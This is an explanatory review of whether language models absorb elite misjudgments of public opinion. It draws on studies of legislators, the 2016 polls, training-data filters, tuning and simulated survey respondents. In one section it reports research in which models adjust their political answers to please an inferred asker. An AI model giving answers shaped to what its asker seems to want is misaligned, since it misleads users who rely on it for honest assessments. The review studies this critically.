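# Do Language Models Inherit Elite Blind Spots When They Forecast Political and Social Events?

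## What an elite blind spot is and how a model could inherit one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers, campaigns and companies use them for two tasks that require knowing what the general public thinks and will do.

A *forecasting system* is a language model that gives probabilities for future events, often using a search engine and several runs. A typical prompt might be: "What is the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that voters in Michigan approve a tax on large fortunes this November?" A *simulated respondent* is a language model that answers a survey question as a described person would. The prompt might be: "You are 58, live in rural Ohio, left school at 18, work in a warehouse and usually vote Republican. Do you favor or oppose a 2 percent tax on fortunes above $50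 million?" Researchers call the description a *persona*. A set of simulated respondents is called a *silicon sample* or *synthetic sample*, and can be used in place of a survey of real people.

"Elite" here means people with more education, income or political influence than the average adult. Their blind spots are the things they regularly get wrong about everyone else. A language model could inherit these blind spots because it learns from text, and educated people who are active online write a disproportionate share of that text. If those writers misjudge what everyone else thinks, the model may misjudge it in the same way. *Elite skew* is error in a model's estimates or forecasts that leans toward elite opinion or elite expectations.

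A model could pick up such a skew at either stage of its training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This teaches it grammar and facts, and also who tends to say what, since knowing that a letter comes from a retired farmer helps to predict the letter's next sentence. The choice of text could therefore introduce a skew. In post-training, people or other models compare candidate answers, and the developer tunes the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely, so the raters' preferences could also introduce one. Researchers have looked for a skew in both places. Neither route makes a skew inevitable. Training text also contains polls, election returns and a great deal of angry commentary by people with no influence.

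### How engaged people misread the public

Elites do misjudge public opinion, at least in the United States. In October 2014, Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed candidates for state legislatures, including sitting legislators. They received answers from 1,803 candidates, about a fifth of those they approached. They asked each politician what percentage of people in the district would agree with statements such as "Ban assault rifles." They compared these guesses with the answers residents of the same districts gave to nearly identical items in a national survey of 56,200 people.

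The politicians thought their constituents were more conservative than they were on all seven issues. In the average district, 84 percent of residents wanted background checks for all gun sales, but the politicians' average guess was 48 percent. For same-sex marriage, the figures were 57 and 50 percent. The politicians overestimated support for a conservative proposal to let police question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally, guessing 50 percent when 38 percent agreed. Republicans made larger errors than Democrats, missing by about 15 points on same-sex marriage compared with 2 for Democrats, but even Democrats underestimated support for background checks by 32 points.

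Some of this error could be uncertainty. Politicians who have no idea will guess close to 50 percent, which pulls the average guess well below a true figure of 84 percent. But uncertainty can't explain all of it, because the average guess for an assault rifle ban was 39 percent, well below 50, when true support was 57 percent. Broockman and Skovron suspect that the error comes from the people politicians hear from. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to report having contacted their member of the House of Representatives. This evidence is only suggestive, because contact with politicians wasn't randomly assigned.

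Politicians in the study who represented more liberal districts did give more liberal guesses, and the relation was strong and close to linear. Their guesses put the districts in roughly the right order but were at the wrong level nearly everywhere. This is relevant to language models because a test that measured only correlation would have missed the error.

Politicians are a special case, because hearing from constituents is part of their job. Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, studied unelected elites such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists. These people misread the public about as badly as politicians did, but their errors had no common ideological direction because they projected their own views onto the public. In the Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), Furnas said that elites who strongly favored a policy overestimated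 public support for it by about 12 percentage points, and those who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about as much. Strong partisans projected no more than weak ones, and people whose profession expects them to keep their politics private projected as much as the rest.

In *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"*, Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024) reran the analysis, used a different national survey to measure public opinion, and tried other statistical models. The finding largely held, though they describe its size as about ten points. Furnas and LaPira did not ask ordinary people to guess public opinion, so their study can't show whether elites are unusual in projecting their own views onto the public. Psychologists find the same projection in the general population. The distinction may matter little for a language model, because if everybody projects, the errors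 that reach the training text are mostly those of the people who write the most.

All of these studies concern beliefs about opinion. The best-known record of how well people forecast events comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent roughly two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who made a living from political and economic commentary or advice. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert had trouble beating simple rules, such as extending the recent trend. Accuracy had little to do with whether an expert was on the left or the right. It was more closely related to style of thinking, with experts who explained everything by one big idea doing worse than those who drew on many. These findings are good reason to doubt that a model gets better at forecasting by absorbing expert commentary. They are weak evidence that elite forecasts are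 skewed in a particular direction, because Tetlock mostly documented overconfidence, and overconfident people can be wrong in any direction.

### The state polls of 2016

Polls have a more mechanical version of the same problem, because college graduates answer surveys more readily than other people do. Pollsters can correct for this by weighting responses. They count each graduate as slightly less than one person and each non-graduate as slightly more, until the share of graduates in the sample matches their share of the population.

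In 2016 many pollsters did not weight their polls by education. A committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, reviewed the final polls. In *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023) found that 18 percent of the final polls in Michigan and 27 percent of those in Wisconsin were weighted by education, compared with 52 percent of national polls. (The committee assumed that pollsters who would not disclose their method had not weighted by education, so the true shares may be slightly higher.) Donald Trump narrowly won both states after the polls had shown Hillary Clinton ahead.

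Two pollsters later reweighted their polls by education. The University of New Hampshire's last poll had Clinton ahead by 11 points in a state she won by 0.4, and reweighting turned that lead into a tie. Michigan State University's poll had her ahead by 17 points in a state she lost by 0.2, and reweighting reduced the lead to 10.

The New Hampshire pollster had skipped the education weight for years and still had a good record. In 2012 the most and the least educated voters both leaned heavily to Barack Obama, while those in the middle split about evenly. Having too many respondents with postgraduate degrees did no great harm, since they voted much like the people who were missing. In 2016 support for Clinton rose steadily with education, and the well educated became, as Kennedy and colleagues put it, "terrible proxies" for the rest. An unrepresentative sample misleads only on questions where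 the people in it differ from the people left out, and the same should be true of a language model's training text.

Education explains only part of the miss. About 13 percent of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the last week, and they favored Trump, by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin. Online polls that weighted by education did no better than those that did not. Michigan State's poll, mostly conducted before mid-October, was still off by 10 points after correcting for education. However, *Predicting 2016 State Election Results with a National Tracking Poll and MRP* (Kiewiet de Jonge and Langer, 2017) used 9,485 interviews from a national poll to model turnout and vote by education, age, race, gender and a few facts about each state. It got every state's winner right except Michigan's. It was published after the result was known, which makes the exercise easier, but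 it suggests that the information was available to anyone who adjusted properly. The problem continued in 2020, when the polls had their largest error on the national popular vote in 40 years (AAPOR, 2022).

### Why "elite" does not mean "left"

Elite errors have gone in both political directions, so the human record does not support treating elite skew as left-wing bias or reading the 2016 story as one of educated liberals overrating a Democrat. The state legislators erred to the right, and the unelected elites erred toward their own beliefs. Polls have no fixed lean either. Polls underestimated the Democratic candidate in 2000 and 2012, and Kennedy and colleagues liken the direction of the error in any given year to a coin flip.

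Elites are to the left of the public on some issues and to the right on others. In *Political Elites Are More Supportive of Progressive Policies Than the Average Voter*, Furnas and LaPira (2021) asked more than 3,500 elites and a sample of likely voters about the same ten policies. The elites either held significant authority in government or had jobs that positioned them to influence those who did. Among political independents, elites were to the left of voters on immigration: 91 percent of elites and 64 percent of voters supported a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, while 34 percent of elites and 62 percent of voters supported more deportations. But Republican elites were well to the right of Republican voters on a 2 percent tax on fortunes above $50 million, which just over 25 percent of the elites favored, compared with more than 55 percent of the voters.

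The *elite–public gap*, the share of an elite group holding a view minus the share of all adults who hold it, can also be close to zero. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) summarizes Kertzer's analysis of experiments on both elites and ordinary citizens. Only 19 of 162 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in how the two groups responded. Elites and the public also held similar foreign policy attitudes once Kertzer controlled for demographic characteristics, which hints that some of what looks like an insider's outlook is due to characteristics such as age and education.

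The errors most likely to end up in a model are probably those that elites of both parties share, because opposite errors in the two groups' writings may partly offset each other in a large body of text. Furnas named four shared errors in the Niskanen Center interview. Democratic and Republican elites overestimated the popularity of a carbon tax and a path to citizenship, and underestimated the popularity of a wealth tax and clean energy subsidies for people on low incomes.

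Projection cannot fully explain why elites misjudge support for the wealth tax. Democratic elites support the tax at a higher rate than Democratic voters do, yet they still underestimate its popularity. Their error matches something like the conventional wisdom about what the public will accept. The Democratic legislators who thought their districts were more conservative than they were seem to have made a similar error. A model could inherit either elites' own opinions or their beliefs about the public, and on some issues these would bias its estimates in opposite directions.

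### Three claims that need separate evidence

People discussing bias in language models often confuse three claims: that a model gives elite opinions when asked for its view, that it misjudges what the public thinks, and that its forecasts of events err in the direction of elite opinion. A hypothetical example shows how one can be true without the others. Suppose twenty states vote on a wealth tax that 40 percent of elites and 58 percent of the public support, and it passes in fifteen of them, or 75 percent.

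| | Answer when asked for its own view | Estimate of public support | Average probability given to passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Oppose | 58% | 75% |
| Model B | Favor | 49% | 75% |
| Model C | Favor | 58% | 50% |

Model A gives the same opinion of the tax as most elites, but it estimates public support and forecasts the result accurately, as a pollster who dislikes the tax could. Model B misjudges public opinion but forecasts well, perhaps because it looks up how similar measures have fared instead of reasoning from its own estimate of opinion. Model C correctly estimates that the tax is popular but still forecasts that it will struggle, perhaps because the commentators in its training data always predict that the opponents' advertising will win. A questionnaire about political values would flag only Model A, even though Model A makes neither of these errors.

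Real forecasters' backgrounds also don't always predict their forecasts. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) studied Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a candidate wins, so the price can be read as a probability. Its election traders in 2024 differed sharply from the electorate, as 86 percent were men and half were under 30. Their money came from areas that had voted only 28 percent Republican, yet 60 percent of it went to Republican positions. People who traded more than 100 times accounted for 93 percent of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to the politics of their home area.

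Crane and Strumpf show that the distortion in a betting price is the product of two quantities: how unrepresentative the traders are, and how far their beliefs about the outcome depend on who they are. If either is zero, the price is not distorted. The same reasoning applies to writers, and it matches the lesson of the 2012 polls.

Their evidence that the prices were accurate deserves more caution. Kalshi supplied the trading data, and a presidential race is a single outcome no matter how many days of prices are scored, so any forecaster who leaned toward Trump in 2024 looked good. In the thinly traded House races, a poll-based model was more accurate than the exchange. On PredictIt, a smaller exchange that capped each trader at $850 per contract, registered Democrats put 36 percent of their shares on Trump in 2016, while registered Republicans put 58 percent. Having serious money at risk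 seems to keep people's preferences out of their forecasts, and a language model has no money at risk. Kalshi's traders show that an unrepresentative group can produce forecasts without a matching lean, but only models' own forecasts can show whether the same is true of models trained on unrepresentative text.

### How to measure the error, and what inheritance predicts

*Signed error* is the estimate minus the truth. For Clinton's lead, the signed error was 11 − 0.4 = +10.6 points in the New Hampshire poll and 17 − (−0.2) = +17.2 points in the Michigan State poll, for an average of +13.9 points.

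*Root-mean-square error* (RMSE) measures the typical size of errors regardless of direction, giving large errors more weight. It is the square root of the average squared error: √((10.6² + 17.2²) / 2) ≈ 14.3 points. Here RMSE is close to the average signed error, which happens when almost all the error is in one direction. If one poll had overestimated Clinton by 14 points and the other had overestimated Trump by 14, the RMSE would have been 14 and the average signed error zero.

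The *Brier score* is a similar measure for probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave Clinton a 90 percent chance in 2016 scored (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and one who gave her a 50 percent chance scored (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. Like RMSE, the Brier score does not show whether forecasts were too high or too low. To see that Model C's forecasts were too low on average, one has to compare its average forecast with the share of measures that passed, which gives 50 − 75 = −25 points.

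The average error also depends on how the errors are signed. In the survey of state legislators, the errors were negative on the five liberal proposals and positive on the two conservative ones, but on all seven the legislators thought the public was more conservative than it was. The raw average across the issues is −9.1 points. If every error toward conservatism is counted as positive, the average is 13.5 points. For elite skew, the natural convention is to count an error as positive when it runs toward the elite position, whichever side that is.

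With these measures the inheritance hypothesis becomes definite enough to fail. Write *p* for the share of the public that supports a policy, *e* for the share of elites, and *m* for the model's estimate of public support. In its simplest form, where what the model absorbs is elite opinion, the hypothesis is

*m* = *p* + λ(*e* − *p*) + noise,

where λ (lambda) is the fraction of the way that the model has drifted from the public toward the elite. At λ = 0 there is no skew, and at λ = 1 the model simply reports what elites think. Take the invented wealth tax, with *p* = 58 and *e* = 40. A λ of one quarter gives an estimate of 58 + 0.25 × (40 − 58) = 53.5 percent, an error of 4.5 points toward the elite side.

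Two predictions follow. First, errors should run toward elite opinion, so the model should underrate the wealth tax and overrate the path to citizenship, whereas a model that merely leaned left would overrate both. Second, errors should grow with the gap between elite and public opinion. At the same λ, an 18-point gap produces a 4.5-point error and a 4-point gap produces a 1-point error. A regression of errors on gaps can detect this pattern. The same logic applies to each simulated respondent. The simulated warehouse worker in Ohio should differ more from real warehouse workers than a simulated lawyer does from real lawyers, at least on questions where the two groups disagree.

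Improperly weighted polls also lean toward educated people, and models use polls as evidence. A model that had repeated Michigan State's published figure in 2016 would have missed by 17 points in the direction that college graduates voted, even without any influence from elite writing. The remaining prediction is that, if models have a skew of their own, their errors toward the elite side should be larger than those of ordinary polls available at the same time.

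## What text selection and tuning put into a model

### Who writes the text and what filters keep

Developers take much of their pretraining text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A lot of the archive is boilerplate, spam and computer code, so they run it through a *quality filter*, a program that scores each page and discards those that score low. For GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell random Common Crawl pages from text the company considered good: Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The more a page resembled those sources, the more likely the filter was to keep it.

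The people behind those sources are not representative of the public. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit's users were men, 59 percent were under 30, and 43 percent called themselves liberal, compared with 19 percent who called themselves conservative. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested whose writing such a filter scores highly by rebuilding it and scoring 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers suit this test because they contain roughly the same kind of writing across different neighborhoods.

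Articles from richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. With the other factors held constant, a school's average score rose by one percentage point for every 17-point increase in the share of local adults with a college degree, and by another point for each doubling of home values. These effects are modest individually but larger in combination. Based on the regression's coefficients, a school in a wholly urban county where 60 percent of local adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in a wholly rural county where 20 percent do and homes are worth a quarter as much. All the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Subject matter made a bigger difference, as opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter gave reliable and unreliable news outlets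 similar scores.

A larger study found a weaker preference of the same kind. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) ran ten filters over 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves. Five quality filters scored people in less prestigious occupations slightly lower. With the GPT-3-style filter, cutting the lowest-scoring tenth of pages removed 33 percent of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only the top tenth kept 38 percent of news correspondents' pages. But nearly all the filters favored individuals over organizations, and a country's wealth had no significant relation to its scores. Much of the occupational pattern seems to come from topic, since home inspectors write about homes, a subject the reference texts seldom cover.

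Newer filters define quality differently. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Meta's Llama 3 model graded 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and a classifier trained on those grades then cut 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1.3 trillion. *DataComp-LM* (2024) keeps the older design of comparing web pages with chosen reference text, but the candidates for that text include forum posts with well-rated comments. Developers also mix the filtered sets, and *SmolLM2* (2025) reports a blend of 60 percent educational pages and 40 percent pages from the more conversational DataComp-LM set. A filter that selects textbook-like pages could easily favor educated writers more than GPT-3's filter did, but that is a guess, because neither the school newspaper study nor *AboutMe* covers filters built on a model's ratings.

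The political content of current training sets is better documented. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data behind three open models and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 percent of pretraining documents leaned either way. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the pretraining data, and by between 4.5 and 6.3 to one in the post-training data. In a test on news, the labelling missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

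Filtering does not look like the main cause of this tilt. The two most carefully curated pretraining sets had the lowest ratios (1.7 and 1.8), and the two least curated had the highest (2.3 and 2.6).

Ceron and colleagues also compared the training data with the models' answers to 239 policy statements from European voting guides. Across eight policy areas, a model's stances and those in its training documents had an average correlation of 0.88. This does not by itself show inheritance, because the four pretraining sets correlate with each other at 0.96, so a model's answers would probably correlate with data it had never seen. The lean is also only partly an elite one. The stances in the documents are mostly against restrictive migration policy, an issue on which American elites differ from voters, but they also favor a larger welfare state, a view that is not peculiar to the well-off.

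### Changing the text on purpose

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested experimentally whether training text changes a model's political leaning, which a correlation cannot show. They continued pretraining two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six bodies of text of similar size: left, center and right versions of news and of Reddit discussion. Then they gave each model the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. GPT-2 wrote replies, which a second program classified as agreement or disagreement. RoBERTa is built to fill in blanks, so the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "disagree" in the sentence "I ___ with this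 statement."

Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, social media text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on that scale and news by 0.64. Feng and colleagues take these small shifts as a sign that a model's existing leanings are hard to change.

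These early results show that training text can cause a political lean, but they come from small models trained on text far more one-sided than anything a developer would choose. They provide little evidence of how strong a lean ordinary training text causes, and no direct evidence about education or income, because the researchers sorted the text by party. The same study compared 14 existing models and found that the BERT family, which includes RoBERTa, was more socially conservative than the GPT series. Feng and colleagues suspect that the older models learned more from books and the newer ones more from the web. If so, the direction of the lean depends on which writers dominate the training text, and it could change again as that text changes.

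### What tuning changes

The best-known evidence that models reflect elite opinions concerns post-training. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer and compared these probabilities with how 60 groups of Americans answered.

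Their measure of agreement respects the order of the options. For a question with *N* options it is

agreement = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1),

averaged over all questions. *W*, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest amount of shifting that turns one spread of answers into the other, with a move to the neighboring option counted as 1. Suppose the options run from "a great deal" through "a fair amount" and "not much" to "not at all." Half a group picks the first and half the second, while the model puts all its probability on the third. Half the answers must move two places and half must move one, so *W* is 1.5 and agreement is 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5.

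Models that had only been through pretraining agreed most with people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models agreed most with liberal, well-educated, high-income and less religious people. The scores for one untuned and one tuned OpenAI model show the change, and also its size:

| Group | davinci (untuned) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
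| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

Before tuning, the model agreed more with the poorer group, by 2.4 points; after tuning, it agreed more with the richer group, by 1.6 points. Both gaps are much smaller than the drop in agreement with every group. Santurkar and colleagues trace this drop to the tuned model's tendency to put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. For example, it approved of Joe Biden with near certainty, which no real group of liberals would do. Such a model gives a group's most common answer but leaves out the disagreement within the group, which is a different fault from leaning toward that group.

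The raters are an obvious possible cause of the shift. OpenAI had reported that the people who rated answers for an earlier system were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. But the company has not said who rated answers for the models in the study. Tuning also doesn't seem to guarantee the shift, since AI21's tuned model stayed close to the pattern of the untuned ones.

Later experiments suggest that example answers, and not only raters, shape the political positions a model expresses. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference optimization, in which it learns from comparisons of candidate answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both steps, using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Most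 of the change in the models' answers came early in fine-tuning and depended on the examples. On immigration, one Llama model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 points when it imitated a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. When it imitated a synthetic set of task instructions, the share of neutral answers hardly changed and support for immigration rose by 15 points. Preference optimization usually changed the models' positions less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets take much the same political positions, but one method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points.

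Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested education directly. They picked 156 survey questions on which the majority answers of two education groups differ, along with similar sets for party and religion. They then tuned three small models on reworded versions of some of the questions, varying the share of example answers that took one group's side from 0 to 100 percent. Tuning exaggerated the imbalance in the examples. If 70 percent of them took one group's side, the tuned model typically gave that group's answer on more than 70 percent of the questions. The lean also spread, in weaker form, to questions outside the training set. Such exaggeration could turn a mild imbalance among raters or example writers into a noticeable one in a product.

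Two other findings by Liu and colleagues bear on current models. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers tracked the mixture closely instead of exaggerating it. And when a smaller model was trained on a tuned model's output, it picked up the tuned model's preferences even though the training material contained no opinion questions. A developer who trains on another model's output could therefore introduce a political lean without seeing any political text. However, the experiment used a high concentration of survey answers, and ordinary tuning data contain few of them.

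Newer models show a weaker education pattern than the 2023 results suggest. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports how closely five models match the survey answers of different education groups, on a scale to 100. Four of them match adults without a high school diploma worst, while the fifth, the small open model OLMo 2, matches that group best. Claude 3.5 scores 88.8 for adults without a diploma and 92.2 for people with postgraduate degrees, but it scores highest (93.7) for people who attended college without finishing. For Qwen 2.5, the gap between the least and most educated groups is 1.2 points.

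### The presumed auditor

Audits still find that models' political opinions lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three standard questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. All six leaned left on all three. On the 500 Pew questions that most divide the parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77 percent of the time.

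When Törnberg and Schimmel began the prompt with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85 and 93 percent. They attribute the difference to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer its user seems to want, and argue that the questionnaire alone already implies a left-leaning asker. When they asked the models to describe the person behind the questions, 94 percent of the replies mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When asked which answer this person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time.

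The objection is serious, but Törnberg and Schimmel partly concede its limits. They call the models' left lean under ordinary audit conditions real. The lean also survived when the asker was an "ordinary American" or a retiree filling in a survey. Those askers shifted answers to the right less than a tenth as much as the conservative did. Some of the conservative's larger effect may come from the models following instructions, if they treated the opening words as a request for conservative answers. The researchers' main reply is that the models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right. That pattern fits adapting to the asker better than holding a fixed position, but a sample of six models is weak support.

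This finding bears on elite skew. If a model shapes its answers to suit an imagined academic, its elite lean could come from the situation and not from its beliefs about the world. A forecasting question also implies an asker. The asker's identity shifts a model's opinions, but it may not shift the model's probabilities for real events in the same way. This would be easy to test.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) used 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would...", to compare Llama 3.1 before and after tuning. The tuned version answered every political prompt with a balanced survey of views. Tam argues that the lean in other studies may come from questionnaires that force a model to agree or disagree when it would otherwise do neither.

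Tests that let models write freely only partly support this. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) placed eight models in the libertarian-left quarter of the political compass, based on which arguments they raised, put first and developed at length. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play over several turns and found that seven of its eight models leaned left. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose average was slightly to the right but not distinguishable from neutral. The lean therefore isn't just a product of multiple choice. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that it is a tendency of larger tuned models that answer reliably, and that smaller ones may have no stable position. These results don't rule out accommodation, because a model can also adapt its answers to an assumed asker in an open conversation.

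### The case against inheritance

To predict text well, a model has to learn what each kind of author tends to write. For any prompt, its answer can be thought of as a weighted average:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(author type | prompt) × P(answer | author type, prompt)

The sum runs over types of author. Unrepresentative training text gives educated authors too much weight in the first term, but it doesn't necessarily distort the second term.

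Suppose graduates write 70 percent of the text about a wealth tax, and 40 percent of graduates and 65 percent of non-graduates favor the tax. Asked for a view with no further context, the model would favor the tax with probability 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 65 = 47.5 percent. In a population where 35 percent are graduates, true support is 0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 65 = 56 percent, so the model's answer is nearly 9 points too low. But the model still represents each group's views accurately, so asking about each group separately and weighting the replies by education, as pollsters do, will recover the true figure.

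Several findings support this picture. Santurkar and colleagues found that untuned models, trained only on the supposedly elite text, agreed most with people on low incomes. Before tuning, Tam's Llama model wrote in the voice of whichever author the prompt suggested. It completed a sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own voice, used "we" for the American Civil Liberties Union, and called Medicare for All a disaster. Tuning made the output neutral but left in place the internal patterns that separate the parties. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) finds that quality filters leave most toxic content in the training text. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues used OpenAI models to closely reproduce the 2021 Czech election result from voters' social profiles, though all four models had training data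 from after the election, which may have included the result.

The argument is weakest for groups that write little. A model's information about warehouse workers in Ohio comes from the few who post online, who are probably unusual, and from reporters and researchers who write about the rest. Learning what every sort of author thinks should keep a model from confusing elite opinion with public opinion, but it doesn't protect against the conventional wisdom about what voters will accept. A question about the next election reads like the start of a political column, and the best prediction of a column's next sentence is whatever columnists usually say. If columnists are wrong in a consistent direction, as they seem to be about the wealth tax, accurate text prediction will reproduce their error.

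Studies of training can therefore show how elite views might reach a forecast, and they have shown fairly well how such views reach a model's opinions. They cannot show that the forecasts are wrong, because a model's opinions need not carry over into its forecasts. The closest evidence of a link comes from the second half of Feng and colleagues' experiment, in which they trained the left- and right-leaning versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy was about the same, but the errors differed by which group the speech attacked and by the politics of the news source. A political lean acquired from text can evidently affect judgments that have right and wrong answers, and an average score can hide the effect.

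## Simulated respondents compared with real surveys

The most direct way to find out whether a model misjudges the public is to have it answer a survey as if it were members of the public, then compare its answers with real people's. Low response rates give pollsters a practical reason to want this to work. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) estimates that only 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them. Companies now market simulated respondents as a cheaper substitute.

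### How a simulated sample is made

To simulate a survey, a researcher first writes personas for the model to answer as. For *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) took 1,500 American adults from a real survey and described each one's age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party in a few lines of text. He did this for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and would lose business if simulations worked well.

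The researcher then sends the model one persona with a question and its answer options. Morris instructed the model to stand in for a human respondent and return, word for word, the option that persona would most likely choose. Repeating this for every persona produces a dataset that looks like ordinary poll data.

Instead of asking for one answer, a researcher can ask the model to state a probability for each option, such as 65 percent "approve," 30 percent "disapprove" and 5 percent "don't know." This is called *verbalized sampling*. Either way, the researcher finally weights the personas, as pollsters weight respondents. If persona *i* has weight *wᵢ* and probability *pᵢ* of saying yes, the estimate is

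support = Σ *wᵢpᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

When the model gives single answers, every *pᵢ* becomes 0 or 1, which can change the result a great deal. A persona that is 60 percent likely to say yes counts as 0.6 of a yes if the researcher uses probabilities, but as a full yes if the model always returns the most likely answer.

Suppose half the population is rural and half is urban, and 60 percent of rural residents and 45 percent of urban residents favor a proposal. True support is 52.5 percent. Suppose also that a model has learned these figures exactly, but is given only where each persona lives and always returns the most likely answer. It will answer yes for every rural persona and no for every urban one. Its estimate of total support, 50 percent, is only 2.5 points too low, but its estimate is 40 points too high for rural residents and 45 points too low for urban residents. An accurate total is therefore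 weak evidence that a simulation has captured anyone's opinions. Weighting the personas can't correct the group estimates, because it leaves each persona's answer unchanged.

Companies often call simulated respondents *digital twins*. For Verasight's most elaborate version, code-named THESEUS, Morris, Leff and Enns drew the records of 1,000 adult citizens from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which covers age, race, education, income and location but not politics. They used about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reason through each profile and assign probabilities to the answers to 16 questions.

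In one variant, they also asked the model directly what share of the population would give each answer. They then shifted all the personas' probabilities until their combined estimate lay halfway between its original value and the direct estimate. This variant did better on hard questions about recent events. However, while the personas rely on what the model has learned about types of people, the direct estimate relies on what it has learned, or can look up, about the public as a whole, which may include the conventional wisdom of political commentators.

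### Early promise

Argyle, Busby and colleagues popularized the idea in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. The model's answers were close enough to the participants' own that the researchers proposed using such "silicon samples" in social science.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) were more skeptical in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. They had ChatGPT play respondents from the 2016 and 2020 ANES and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer," a scale from cold to warm. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied less than real people's. The results also changed with the wording of the prompt, and the same prompt gave different results over a three-month period.

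*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) observes that later researchers have mostly cited that study as evidence that models get the averages right. It also raises the problem of leakage. The ANES is public and much discussed, so a model may have learned its results in training, and nobody has established how much of the early success came from memory.

### Questions that everyone polls and questions that few do

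Pew Research Center tested synthetic surveys built from digital twins and found that they estimate public opinion poorly (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers*, September 2026). The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

In Morris's first test, reported by Verasight, the best of several OpenAI models differed from the real survey results by an average of 4 percentage points per answer option, and the worst by 23. The best model estimated Donald Trump's approval at 39 percent and disapproval at 60 percent, compared with 42 and 55 percent in the real survey.

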